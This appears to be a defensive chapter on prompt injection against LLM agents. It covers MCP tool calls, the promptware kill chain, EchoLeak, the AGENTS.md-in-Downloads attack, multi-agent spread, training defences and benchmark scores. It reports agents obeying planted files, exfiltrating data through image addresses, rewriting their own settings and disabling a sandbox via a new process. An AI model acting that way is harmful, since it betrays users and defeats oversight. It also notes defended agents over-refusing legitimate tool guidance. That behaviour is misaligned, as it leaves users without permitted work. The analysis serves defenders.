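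By default, MCP clients should assume that an unlabelled tool may be destructive. In practice, though, most clients trust a server because the user installed it, and draw no further distinctions. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex's command-line version looks for the read-only label first and may approve a call automatically if it finds one. A false label could therefore let a call skip the confirmation dialog, unless the client separately checks whether to trust the server.

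*Exploit Tool Invocation Prompt for Tool Behavior Hijacking in LLM-Based Agentic System* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that some coding tools let the model itself label a command as safe. The safety check must happen outside the model, because text that misleads the model about what to do can also mislead it about whether the action is safe.

For the mail assistant, an outside check could compare the recipient with the user's contact list and the attachment with the file the user named. It could also refuse to send private files once the assistant has read mail from a stranger. These rules work regardless of how the model judges the call, provided it can't edit the records they use. Whole-system designs extend this approach to everything an agent does. A person can also make this check, but only if the dialog shows the actual recipient and file.

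After an incident, an investigator needs to know whether a bad rule approved a tool call or the call never went through the check. A log entry that records only the status "approved" doesn't help much with this. It should also include the rule or person that approved the call and the exact arguments.

### The credentials

Once a call has permission to run, the client usually attaches an access token, a string that a service accepts in place of a password. The model doesn't need to see the token. The mail service accepts any permitted call that arrives with it. This is how the assistant becomes the confused deputy Willison warned of when he discussed MCP.

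Some servers make this worse by forwarding the caller's token to another service, which is known as token passthrough. The second service then attributes everything the server does to the user. If the mail service's log shows that the user sent a message at 3 a.m., an investigator can't tell from that entry whether the user, the assistant or the server sent it. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers for this pattern, and 33 of the 42 cases he checked by hand were real.

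The remedy is to give the assistant its own identity and a separate token for each service. Each token should carry only the rights the task needs, so an assistant that summarises mail would get a token that can't send mail.

A server may also have no credential check at all. Kraishan's scanner flagged 9.57% of servers as accepting network calls without authentication. About 71% of the flags he checked in this category were correct, which suggests a true figure of nearly 7%. Anyone who can reach such a server can call its tools without misleading an agent, and the server may have no caller identity to log.

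The July 2026 revision of MCP made it harder for a malicious server to get a client to hand its credentials to an impostor. Clients must now store credentials under the identity of the authorization server that issued them, must not use them with another authorization server, and must register again if the authorization server changes. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced that support for the revision was being added across Claude products, so it did not reach every client at once.

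The same revision also added conventions for tracing a call across systems. Tracing can help an investigator connect the assistant's log with the mail service's, but it doesn't show whose text influenced the call.

Servers also return identifiers, or handles, for things such as saved drafts, and the model copies these into later calls. The current MCP specification calls a handle "a name, not a capability", meaning that, unlike Hardy's capability, it should not grant access by itself. That is sensible because handles are copied as ordinary text, and anyone who can plant text may be able to supply a different one. The mail server should therefore check on every call whether the user may open the draft. Servers without authentication can't do this, so the specification advises them to make handles hard to guess and limit how long they last.

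### The returned result

The model usually treats a tool's result as an account of what happened. The server's operator controls the whole result, and strangers may control parts of it, such as the body of an email. Under the specification, servers must sanitise their outputs, and clients should validate results before passing them to the model.

A server can publish a schema listing the fields a tool's result should contain and the type of each one. The client can then reject a result that has a sentence where there should be a number. But the body of an email is a text field, so planted instructions in it still match the schema.

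Error messages can let a server manipulate an agent. The specification recommends passing a tool's own errors to the model so that it can correct the call and try again, for example when a date is in the wrong format. Text from the server is therefore meant to influence the next call. A dishonest server could use an error message to ask for information that the tool doesn't need, and the log would contain only a failed call followed by a slightly different one that worked, which is a common sequence. A client can reduce this risk by putting every retry through the full permission check and flagging any argument that changed without a reason.

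A result can also be false. A tool might report that it sent the lease when it didn't, or fail to mention that it sent a second copy elsewhere. The assistant's log would record a success in both cases. For important actions, the client should compare the result with a record that the tool doesn't control, such as the mail service's list of sent messages.

Checking a tool once, before use, isn't enough. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same calls to 16 MCP servers over 77 days and found that seven tools later returned different results than at the start, though every server's version number stayed the same. One of the seven reported current weather, so a change in results isn't necessarily suspicious. But a client that checked only version numbers would have missed all seven changes, and a hash of a tool's description can't detect a change in the tool's code.

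## How does an attack pass from input to tool calls to generated content?

An attack often continues after a bad tool call, through what the agent writes next. This can be a reply to the user, a file, a note for its own later use or a message to another agent. A defender who traces the whole sequence can see each point where a control might have stopped the attack.

### The seven stages of promptware

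In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue that prompt injection has developed into a form of malware. They call it promptware, meaning text, images or audio that do harm by exploiting an application's language model. In security, a "kill chain" is the series of steps an attack has to complete, and a defender who breaks one can often stop the rest.

Brodt and colleagues' chain has seven stages. They applied it to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The last column below shows how many of these cases they marked for each stage in their main table.

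| Stage | What happens in an LLM application | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something its training or instructions rule out | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The text has the model look for files, tools and other things it could use | 1 |
| Persistence | The text survives into later sessions | 17 |
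| Command and control | The application keeps fetching new orders from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The application does the harm the attacker wanted | 36 |

An attack can skip stages or combine them. Reconnaissance comes later than in ordinary hacking, where attackers study a target before they break in. Attackers first get the planted text into the model's input, then use it to make the model gather information about the system. Most attackers don't need this stage, because they write the text for a product they already know.

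An attack can persist in two ways. An email can sit in a mailbox until a search brings it back into the context, which happens only if it seems relevant to someone's question. Text in an assistant's long-term memory is more dependable for the attacker, because the assistant reads its memory in every later conversation. Command and control needs both some kind of persistence and an application that fetches text from the internet, so that the attacker can keep changing the instructions.

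None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, but 7 of the 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. No case went beyond five stages.

These counts probably overstate how far real attacks have developed. Many of the cases are researchers' demonstrations, so the trend partly reflects what researchers chose to try and what newer products can do. The definition of persistence is also broad. Nine of the 17 persistent cases qualify only because the planted text stayed in a message or document that the application could retrieve again. If that didn't count as persistence, 17 cases rather than 22 would reach four stages.

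### Where the comparison with malware fails

Planted text may work on one attempt and fail on the next, whereas malware usually does the same thing each time it runs on the same kind of machine. Brodt and colleagues themselves list this inconsistency as a difference between prompt injection and other kinds of injection. Planted text also has no fixed form. Antivirus software can recognise a known program by its hash, but an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly without changing its meaning.

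The comparison is weakest at privilege escalation. In an ordinary attack, this stage gives the intruder rights that the hijacked account did not have. A jailbreak only gets the model to use rights it already had, and a confused deputy attack doesn't need a jailbreak, because the harmful request looks like routine work. Brodt and colleagues accept that initial access alone may be enough in such cases, yet they find escalation in 33 of 36 because they count quite different things as escalation. For EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw described below, they count the assistant's automatic mixing of retrieved mail with other material, which isn't a jailbreak.

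Remote control of an agent through text alone is also rare. In October 2024, a researcher demonstrated it by storing instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it repeatedly check a public web page for new ones. A January 2026 attack on Microsoft Copilot did something similar within a single session. In several other cases, the planted text only got the agent to run a program, and ordinary malware carried out the rest of the attack.

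Brodt and colleagues offer the chain as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". It works well for that purpose because a team that thinks only about blocking planted text will have no plan for removing it from an assistant's memory.

### Routes through the agent

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, reviewed work from 2023 to 2025 and organised attacks by the components they pass through. They describe five paths:

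- Direct injection leads to a harmful tool call.
- Indirect injection leads to a harmful tool call.
- One tool prepares the ground for another. For example, a program writes a file, and a second tool later reads it.
- Poisoned documents enter a searchable collection, a later question retrieves them, and they shape the answer.
- One agent passes hostile text to the next.

They draw these paths on a graph in which each arrow shows how one part of the system can influence another. A defender can then look for arrows to cut. They also propose a measure, privilege-escalation distance:

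$$\text{PED} = \min_{u \in U,\ \pi \in \Pi} \text{dist}_G(u, \pi)$$

$U$ is the set of points where untrusted text enters, $\Pi$ is the set of privileged actions, and $\text{dist}_G$ is the number of arrows on the shortest path between two points in the graph $G$. In a simple mail assistant, an email enters the context, the context shapes the model's decision, and the decision produces a call that sends mail, so the distance is three. A permission check before the call would make it four.

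Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat a longer distance as safer because it means more barriers. But by default every arrow counts as one step, so a check that stops 99 attacks in 100 adds the same distance as one that stops none.

An investigator who finds a planted instruction can use the stages to look into what happened next, especially whether the text is still stored somewhere or has spread. A developer can use the paths before any attack to decide where to put a check. Neither the stages nor the paths cover the agent's own writing in much detail. Most of the five paths lead to a tool call or to another agent, and only the path through poisoned documents ends in an answer.

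### What the agent writes can carry the attack

An assistant can send data out through its reply, even if it has no tool for sending data. Many applications display replies as formatted text with links and images. To show an image, the user's program has to request it from the server named in the image's address, and the server's owner sees the whole address. If a misled assistant has put private data in that address, displaying the reply sends the data to the server's owner. A link works the same way, but the user has to click on it.

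A reply can also do harm by misleading its reader. In a December 2024 case in Brodt and colleagues' table, hidden text on a web page changed what ChatGPT's search feature told users. An assistant with access to the victim's email could also deceive the victim's colleagues by writing to them from the victim's account and in the victim's style.

When the output is code, it can last much longer than the conversation. Brodt and colleagues cite a demonstration by the security company Trail of Bits in which text planted in a GitHub issue made GitHub's Copilot insert a backdoor that passed human review. The backdoor would then run wherever the software ran, with no language model involved.

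Lasting memory can carry an attack into later tasks. In a September 2024 demonstration, ChatGPT visited a web page that planted an instruction in its long-term memory. Brodt and colleagues recommend asking the user before anything is stored there. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest recording where each memory came from and how far to trust it, letting old entries expire, and making changes reversible. They list detecting subtle poisoning as an open problem, since a false fact about a supplier looks much like a true one.

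Finally, one agent's output can become part of another agent's outside content, $C_t$. The Morris II worm, which researchers demonstrated in March 2024, got email assistants to copy the planted text into the messages they wrote, so the text reached the recipients' assistants.

### EchoLeak: an email that used the reply as its way out

EchoLeak, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an organisation's emails and files. Aim Security found it in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) describes the attack step by step, based on Aim's published research.

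The attacker sent an employee an email that read like an ordinary business request. Later, when the employee asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal documents. The planted text led Copilot to put confidential details into the address of an image in its reply, and the employee's program tried to load the image.

Microsoft had safeguards at several points. The last column draws on Reddy and Gujral's proposed fixes and shows what each would have to do to break the link.

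| Link | Safeguard at the time | How the attack got past it | What would have broken the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email enters the material Copilot can search | A classifier for planted instructions | The email seemed to address a person | A classifier that also recognised this wording |
| Copilot reads the email alongside internal files | No firm separation | The email arrived with other search results | Keeping outsiders' mail out of answers that use confidential files |
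| Copilot writes the data into an address | A filter that removed outside links | The filter missed a less common link format | Removing outside addresses in every format |
| The user's program requests the image | None on automatic loading itself | The program loaded images without a click | Loading no images from replies automatically |
| The request reaches the attacker | A list of permitted domains | A Microsoft service on the list fetched outside addresses on request | Permitting no service that relays requests |

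The classifier is the least dependable of these, because an attacker can keep rewording the email. Reddy and Gujral also suggest marking outside text as data, but this has the same weakness as role markers. Keeping outsiders' mail away from confidential files is a firmer control, but it would stop an employee from comparing a supplier's offer with an internal budget in the same answer.

Copilot could not send email on its own, so removing a mail-sending tool would have made no difference. A log of tool calls would have contained only an ordinary search. The planted text also included an instruction not to mention the email, so the reply gave the employee no reason to look for it.

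Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack. The term is fair in that the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link, but someone had to ask Copilot a question that brought the email into the context. Their claim that EchoLeak was the first known prompt injection to take data from a production system is harder to accept, because Brodt and colleagues list earlier demonstrations against Bing Chat in June 2023 and Microsoft 365 Copilot itself in August 2024.

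Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim published the details. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Aim demonstrated the full attack chain under controlled conditions, and Microsoft reported no known use of it against customers.

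A related attack, ShadowLeak, shows why monitoring the user's computer may not be enough. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research feature for users who had connected it to Gmail. A planted email contained instructions for the agent to find private data in the inbox and visit a web address that included that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and company network might have no record of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and again there is no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

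### The AGENTS.md file in a Downloads folder

Many coding agents read an instruction file, often named AGENTS.md, when they start work in a folder. Developers write these files to explain how a project works, and they want the agent to follow them. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes the case mentioned earlier, in which such a file in a customer's Downloads folder contained instructions for Codex to install a malicious package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The file looked like routine engineering notes. Forever's monitoring software stopped the installation before any of the package's code ran.

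That much happened on a real machine, but nobody knows how the file got there. Forever demonstrated one possible route, in which a web page saves the file without a click. The news site BleepingComputer tried Forever's demonstration page, and *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) summarises the result. Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such a file without asking by default, though they show a notification. Brave asked first, so the user could have stopped the attack at its first step by refusing.

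Next, someone had to start an agent in that folder. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder. Markovic (2026) explains in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. Users can stop the attack at this step by starting agents only inside projects they know. OpenAI could stop it for everyone by never treating Downloads as trusted.

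For the attack to work, Codex then had to follow the file's instructions. Forever ran the attacker's file in an isolated virtual machine and reports that Codex carried out the attack in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these runs replaced the real package with a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and Forever ran the real package once. The file's length and dull tone seem to have helped, since Codex refuses a short request to install the same package. A better-trained model might refuse the long version too, but attackers can adjust the file.

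The file also had Codex change its own computer-wide settings, so every later Codex session, in any project, would run the attacker's command. This is what Brodt and colleagues call persistence, and a settings file that the agent couldn't edit would have prevented it. NVIDIA recommends similar protection for AGENTS.md files, using security software that monitors them for unexpected changes.

Codex's sandbox blocked network access at first. *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Codex got around this by starting another process with the sandbox and approvals switched off. A sandbox that the operating system enforces on every process the agent starts would have prevented this. On the customer's machine, only the last control worked. It blocked a package already known to be malicious, but would not have blocked a new one.

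Forever also wrote an instruction file for Claude Code, which was harder to mislead. The file asked Claude Code to save a setting that would send its requests and the user's login token to a server Forever controlled. This worked in about half of the attempts, and Forever then used the stolen token to act as the user. Cornelißen adds that in about a fifth of cases, Forever got Claude Code to run Forever's code within the same session. He credits the approval request with stopping the attack half the time, but Claude Code also often refuses such changes by itself, and the published figures don't separate the two causes.

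OpenAI and Anthropic could change which folders an agent trusts and whether it can rewrite its own settings without solving prompt injection. Forever is therefore too generous to the design when it argues that the companies have nothing to patch because the agents worked as designed.

Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, and its figures on exposure need careful reading. It reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, but the "half" in the same post's summary refers to companies whose employees run such assistants at all, which is a very different level of risk.

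This case has no known harm either, and it is unclear what the package would have done on this machine. The planted file relied on a macOS program to start the installation, but David reports that the campaign behind the package delivers malware to Windows systems.

However, attackers are distributing hostile files of this general kind. Google Cloud describes a settings file that makes a code editor download and run a program when someone opens the project folder, and Google's analysts linked it to a threat actor they track. The editor processes that file by fixed rules, whereas an attacker using AGENTS.md would have to mislead a model to get the same result.

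### How attacks spread between agents

Developers often divide a task among several agents. One might read documents, another might run code, and an orchestrator might assign the work and combine the results. Planted text that reaches the document-reading agent can then pass to the others in the messages between them, which a filter on outside content does not check.

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents are less suspicious of each other's requests. They built three small applications and tried to get each of 18 models to install malware. In the first application, the attacker asked the agent directly. In the second, an innocent user's question led the agent to a poisoned document. In the third, one agent read the poisoned document and passed the instruction to a second agent, which could run commands.

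Direct requests worked on 17 of the 18 models (94.4%), and poisoned documents worked on 15 (83.3%). Requests from another agent worked on all 18, including models that had rejected the same command when it came through a different channel.

These are shares of models, so they don't show how often each attack worked. The models also date from July 2025 or earlier. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat fellow agents as inherently trustworthy. That is plausible, but the second agent may also have obeyed because it lacked the context that would have made the command look suspicious. It worked only from what the first agent passed on and had no contact with the user or the document.

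*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) measured success per attempt in a larger system, in which six agents analysed financial documents: an orchestrator and one agent each for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance checks and output. Paul and Nandy tried 14 kinds of attack with 50 texts each. They counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted role. They ran the attacks on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest success rate of the three for each kind of attack, so each figure describes whichever of these old models was most vulnerable to it.

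The table compares the system with only written safety instructions, with the best single added defence, and with all four added defences.

| Where the attack enters | Written instructions only | Best single defence | All four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | 19% | 8.4% (checking text at each agent) | 3.8% |
| Tool results | 43% | 9.5% (checking text at each agent) | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% (signed messages) | 1.2% |
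| The orchestrator's coordination | 28% | 4.5% (detecting unusual message patterns) | 3.4% |

The remaining defence restricts each agent to the tools its role needs. In the tests, it stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, because the restriction is built into the infrastructure and a misled agent can't change it.

Paul and Nandy report a surprisingly low average success rate of 2.8% for the four attacks in this group when messages are signed. Each message carries a cryptographic signature and a record of which agents contributed to it, and the receiver sets aside anything unsigned. That stops an outsider from forging a message. But one of the four attacks comes from an agent already misled by planted text, and that agent would sign its message as usual. Another floods the receiver with long messages, and Paul and Nandy don't list it among the attacks that signing prevents.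 It succeeded 28% of the time without signing. If that rate had not changed, the average for the group would be at least 7%, so either signing helped for a reason they don't explain or the 2.8% is wrong.

Their overall figures have a similar problem. They report that all four defences together cut the attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, weighted across the 14 kinds of attack. The category rates in the table do average 31.2% before the defences are added, but they average 3.2% with all four in place.

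Checking text at each agent also causes false alarms, because the checker wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless messages. Paul and Nandy illustrate delays with a task that has 15 messages between agents. If errors are independent, about 29% of harmless tasks of that length would trigger at least one false alarm.

An attack keeps spreading only if each misled agent misleads more than one other on average. An agent would need to write to at least four others if a message worked 31% of the time, and at least 36 if it worked 2.8% of the time. An attack might therefore stop spreading in a small office system with signed messages but could still spread through a large network of agents.

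### Working out the chance for a whole chain

The following example is invented, and its numbers do not come from any study. An attacker emails a user whose mail assistant can reach private files. The attack works only if the assistant reads the email, follows the planted text, gets permission for the resulting tool call and has some outlet through which the data can leave. Multiplying the chances gives

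$$P = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{follow} \mid \text{read}) \times P(\text{allow} \mid \text{follow}) \times P(\text{outlet} \mid \text{allow})$$

$$P = 0.9 \times 0.02 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.0072$$

Each factor after the first is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. The attacker can expect about 7 successes from 1,000 emails.

| Change | Chance per email | Expected successes in 1,000 emails | Chance of at least one success in 100 emails |
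|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0072 | 7.2 | 51% |
| Halve any one factor | 0.0036 | 3.6 | 30% |
| Halve two factors | 0.0018 | 1.8 | 16% |
| Close the outlet | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Halving any factor has the same effect on the result, so a defender can choose the one easiest to change. Halving the chance that the assistant reads an email would make it useless for half of the user's mail, and halving the chance that it follows planted text might require a better model. A stricter rule for tool calls may be the easiest of the three changes.

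Halving one factor hinders a patient attacker less than the first column suggests. Over 1,000 emails, it lowers the chance of at least one success only from 99.9% to 97%. Closing the outlet keeps that chance at zero however many emails arrive, which is why some designs concentrate on restricting where data can go. This works only if no other outlet remains, though, and EchoLeak sent data out through a service on Microsoft's own list of permitted domains. Closing the outlet also prevents only theft, since an attacker who wants the assistant to delete files doesn't need one.

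The same calculation could improve Dehghantanha and Homayoun's distance measure. If each arrow on their graph had length $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the chance that an attack gets past that step, the shortest route would be the one most likely to succeed, and a check that stopped no attacks would add no distance.

The stages may not be independent, so multiplying separately measured averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose half of all users have loose settings, which allow the call 90% of the time and always leave an outlet open. The other half have strict settings, which allow the call 10% of the time and leave an outlet open 60% of the time. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.8, but the risk per email is 0.0162 for the loose group and 0.0011 for the strict one. The overall risk rises from 0.0072 to 0.0086, and a user with loose settings faces 15 times the risk of a user with strict settings.

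An attacker can also work on each stage separately. Aim's researchers found ways past the classifier, the link filter and the list of permitted domains, then combined them in one email. A safeguard that stops 95% of ordinary attacks may stop very few from someone who has studied it, so multiplying the chances that ordinary attacks pass each stage can make a system look safer than it is.

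## How well do trained models and filters resist?

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports two results for the model without the filters that Anthropic adds to catch injections. On a fixed set of about 1,800 planted attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding. A program that had learned to attack coding agents succeeded in 57% of single attempts.

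Developers have two main ways to make an agent harder to mislead. They can train the model to disregard planted instructions, or add a separate filter that looks for them. Both make attacks less likely to work, but how much less depends heavily on the attacker.

### Training a model to rank instructions

A model can learn to rank the parts of its context, an approach known as an instruction hierarchy. The developer's system instruction ranks highest, the user's request comes next, and tool results have no authority of their own. The training examples put these levels in conflict. For example, an email might contain an instruction for the mail assistant to forward the user's bank statements, and the correct response would be to summarise the email and forward nothing.

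TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI trained through self-play. OpenAI then trains its main models to resist GPT-Red's attacks. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of its indirect ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports lower failure rates for GPT-6 Astra, at 0.01% for direct attacks and 0.21% for indirect ones.

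Direct attacks are probably easier to resist because the rule is simpler. If a user contradicts the developer, the agent should follow the developer. But a tool result contains text that the agent needs for its task, so the agent can't ignore the whole result.

The 0.21% may make the model look more resistant than it is, because OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train and to test it. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that it had kept out of training, but it doesn't mention doing the same for prompt injection.

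Another OpenAI test gives some evidence that the training carries over to unfamiliar situations. Agents with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board, where posts encouraged actions such as disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% isn't typical of ordinary use.

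Google uses a similar method, which Google DeepMind (2025) calls "model hardening". An automated attacker writes injections that target sensitive information, and Google trains Gemini to carry on with the user's request despite them. SecurityWeek reports results for one attack on an email assistant, in which a program keeps its most promising texts and tries new versions until one works. The attack's success rate fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5.

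### Preference training

Instead of showing a model only the correct response, developers can show it a good response and a bad one to the same context. For a context $x$ that contains planted text, the good response $y_w$ does the user's task and the bad response $y_l$ obeys the planted text. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

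$\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi_\theta$ is the one in training. Each fraction shows how much more likely a response has become since training began. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two terms into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly a given change counts. The loss falls as the good response gains probability relative to the bad one.

SecAlign++, a recent defence of this kind, takes its good responses from the original model so that training changes the model's style as little as possible. But the formula rewards only the difference between the good and bad responses, and it lacks an important term to keep the model's behaviour the same when there is no attack.

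### Why an agent can't ignore every instruction in a tool result

Tool results often contain instructions that the agent should follow. If a user asks an agent to change a password, the website may return an instruction to enter a code from the user's inbox. An agent that ignored all instructions in tool results would be safe from planted ones but couldn't change the password.

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) found in *RAISED* that defensive training can produce agents like this. In their example, the original model looked up the code and changed the password. The defended model stopped and asked the user for the code, even though it had been told to finish the task without further help. They found similar failures after ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce set responses, and after SecAlign++.

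One proposed explanation for the failures is unbalanced training examples. They repeatedly penalise the model for following directions in a tool result but seldom reward it for following legitimate ones, so the easiest behaviour to learn is to treat tool results as information and never follow directions in them.

Defensive training also changed how the model answered ordinary questions. Dhouib and colleagues compared three training methods on Gemma-4-12B, a small open model from Google, using the same training data. They measured the change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as they differ. On 500 general questions, the divergence from the original model was 0.0010 for their own method, 29 times as large for direct preference optimization (DPO), and 44 times as large for ordinary fine-tuning.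 They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that the change causes agents to fail at tasks.

In the RAISED method, the original model first invents small test environments. Each has working tools, a user request and a program that checks whether the agent fulfilled the request. The agent can fulfill many of the requests only by acting on legitimate guidance in a tool result. The model solves these tasks and then, in a separate role, writes injections for some of the tool results without seeing the user's request.

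In the second stage, a copy of the model learns to behave on the attacked version of each task as the original did on the clean version:

$$L = \sum_i \text{KL}(q_i, p_i)$$

$L$ is the loss for one solved task, and training lowers its average over all the tasks. The sum covers every position $i$ where the original model wrote a token. At each position, $q_i$ is the original's prediction for the next token after the clean history, and $p_i$ is the copy's prediction after either the clean history or the same history with planted text added. The target is $q_i$ in both cases. The clean examples limit the copy's drift, and the attacked ones train it to ignore the planted text but still use the legitimate guidance around it.

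On AgentDojo, RAISED cut the attack success rate against Gemma from 39.5% to 1.0%. The agent completed 80.5% of tasks under attack, up from 64.0%, and its completion rate without an attack fell by one percentage point. SecAlign++ resisted attacks equally well but lowered the completion rate without an attack by seven points.

Dhouib and colleagues rightly insist on reporting task completion alongside attack success, because an agent that stops calling tools will look secure, as Claude Haiku 4.5 partly did in Rashidi's trials.

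The 1.0% figure covers only attacks written without reference to the defended model. Gemma also wrote its own training attacks, and Hofer and colleagues found that a stronger model writes much more effective ones. RAISED is therefore good evidence that a model can become resistant without losing much usefulness, but it provides little evidence of how well the model would resist a determined attacker.

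### Filters on the text and inside the model

A text filter is a classifier, often a much smaller model, that reads a tool result before the agent does and scores how closely it resembles an injection. If the score exceeds a threshold, the application can remove the text, warn the agent or stop the task.

Other filters are probes, like the one Ye and colleagues used to measure role confusion. Probes check the model's internal activity for patterns that accompany a planted instruction. They need little extra computation because the model already produces that activity as it runs, but building one requires access to the model's internals, which only the provider has if the model is closed.

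Lowering a filter's threshold catches more attacks but interrupts more harmless work, and harmless text is far more common than attacks. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about eight web pages per million. Suppose a web filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless pages, the rate Paul and Nandy measured for their checker of messages between agents. In a million pages, it would raise about 23,000 false alarms and at most about eight true ones. An application that stopped for each alarm would be unusable, so a filter for web pages needs a far lower false alarm rate than one that checks a few suspicious documents.

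Filters also learn from examples of attacks, as trained models do, so both can miss attacks that look different. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier with an email that seemed to address a person. Dhouib and colleagues note that other researchers have evaded PromptGuard, a widely used text filter. Either kind of filter may find nothing to detect in a false bill with the usual layout.

Adding a warning to the context takes fewer resources than running a filter. Google uses such warnings to defend Gemini, along with classifiers, the removal of suspicious links and requests for confirmation. Some developers repeat the user's task after the outside text, and others mark that text as data. But a warning is only more text in the context, so it doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in the outside text. In the AuthorityFlow tests, most poisoned arguments still got through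 when the outside text was marked as data.

### Scores on a shared set of attacks

The closest thing to a common test is a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its public competitions, including the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on many models and now runs them against new ones. The September 2026 version has 37 scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools. Anthropic reports results on 1,804 attacks and OpenAI on 1,810.

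The table shows the chance that at least one attack succeeds, averaged across scenarios. The last column is $1-(1-p)^{15}$, where $p$ is the success rate for a single attempt.

| Model and test | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | Prediction for 15 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, September | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, September | 0.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
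| GPT-6 Astra, September | | 8.5% | |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, September | | 9.2% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, September | | 27.0% | |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |

Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison scored between 24% and 53% within 15 attempts. Anthropic has since released a newer model, described in its *Claude Fable 5.2*, so the September figures no longer cover its latest product.

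The benchmark didn't test all models under the same conditions. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without injection filters, but with classifiers that detect dangerous requests about computer security and biology. In 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, a security request triggered one of these classifiers, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. OpenAI submitted a version of GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. The eightfold gap between the two models is too large to dismiss, but small differences in this table mean little.

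GPT-6 Astra's score also provides a check on OpenAI's internal figure of 0.21%. The success rate within 15 attempts can be at most 15 times the rate for a single attempt, so 8.5% within 15 attempts implies at least 0.57% for one. Gray Swan's attacks therefore worked at least two and a half times as often as GPT-Red's. One would expect this gap if the model had learned to resist GPT-Red's usual attacks particularly well.

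Comparing July scores on this benchmark with September ones would be misleading, because a score depends on the set of attacks as well as the model. Opus 5's chance of failing within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, but the September results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks and also counted answers from the fallback models.

### Why 15 attempts add less than the formula predicts

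All the measured rates in the table are lower than the formula predicts. Rounding could explain this for Fable 5.1 but not for the other four cases. A true rate of 0.07% for Fable 5.1 would appear as 0.1% and give a prediction of 1.0%.

This is probably because successes were concentrated in a minority of scenarios, as they were against Opus 4.5 in the public competition. Once an attack has succeeded in an easy scenario, further successes there add nothing.

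An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose attacks work 3.2% of the time in one scenario out of eight and never work in the rest. The average for a single attempt is 3.2% divided by eight, or 0.4%. Within 15 attempts, the weak scenario falls with probability

$$1-(1-0.032)^{15} \approx 0.386$$

Dividing this by eight gives an average of 4.8%. Both averages match Opus 5's September results. The real pattern is probably less extreme, but an operator whose agent does the kind of work in the weak scenario faces a 39% risk, not the 4.8% average.

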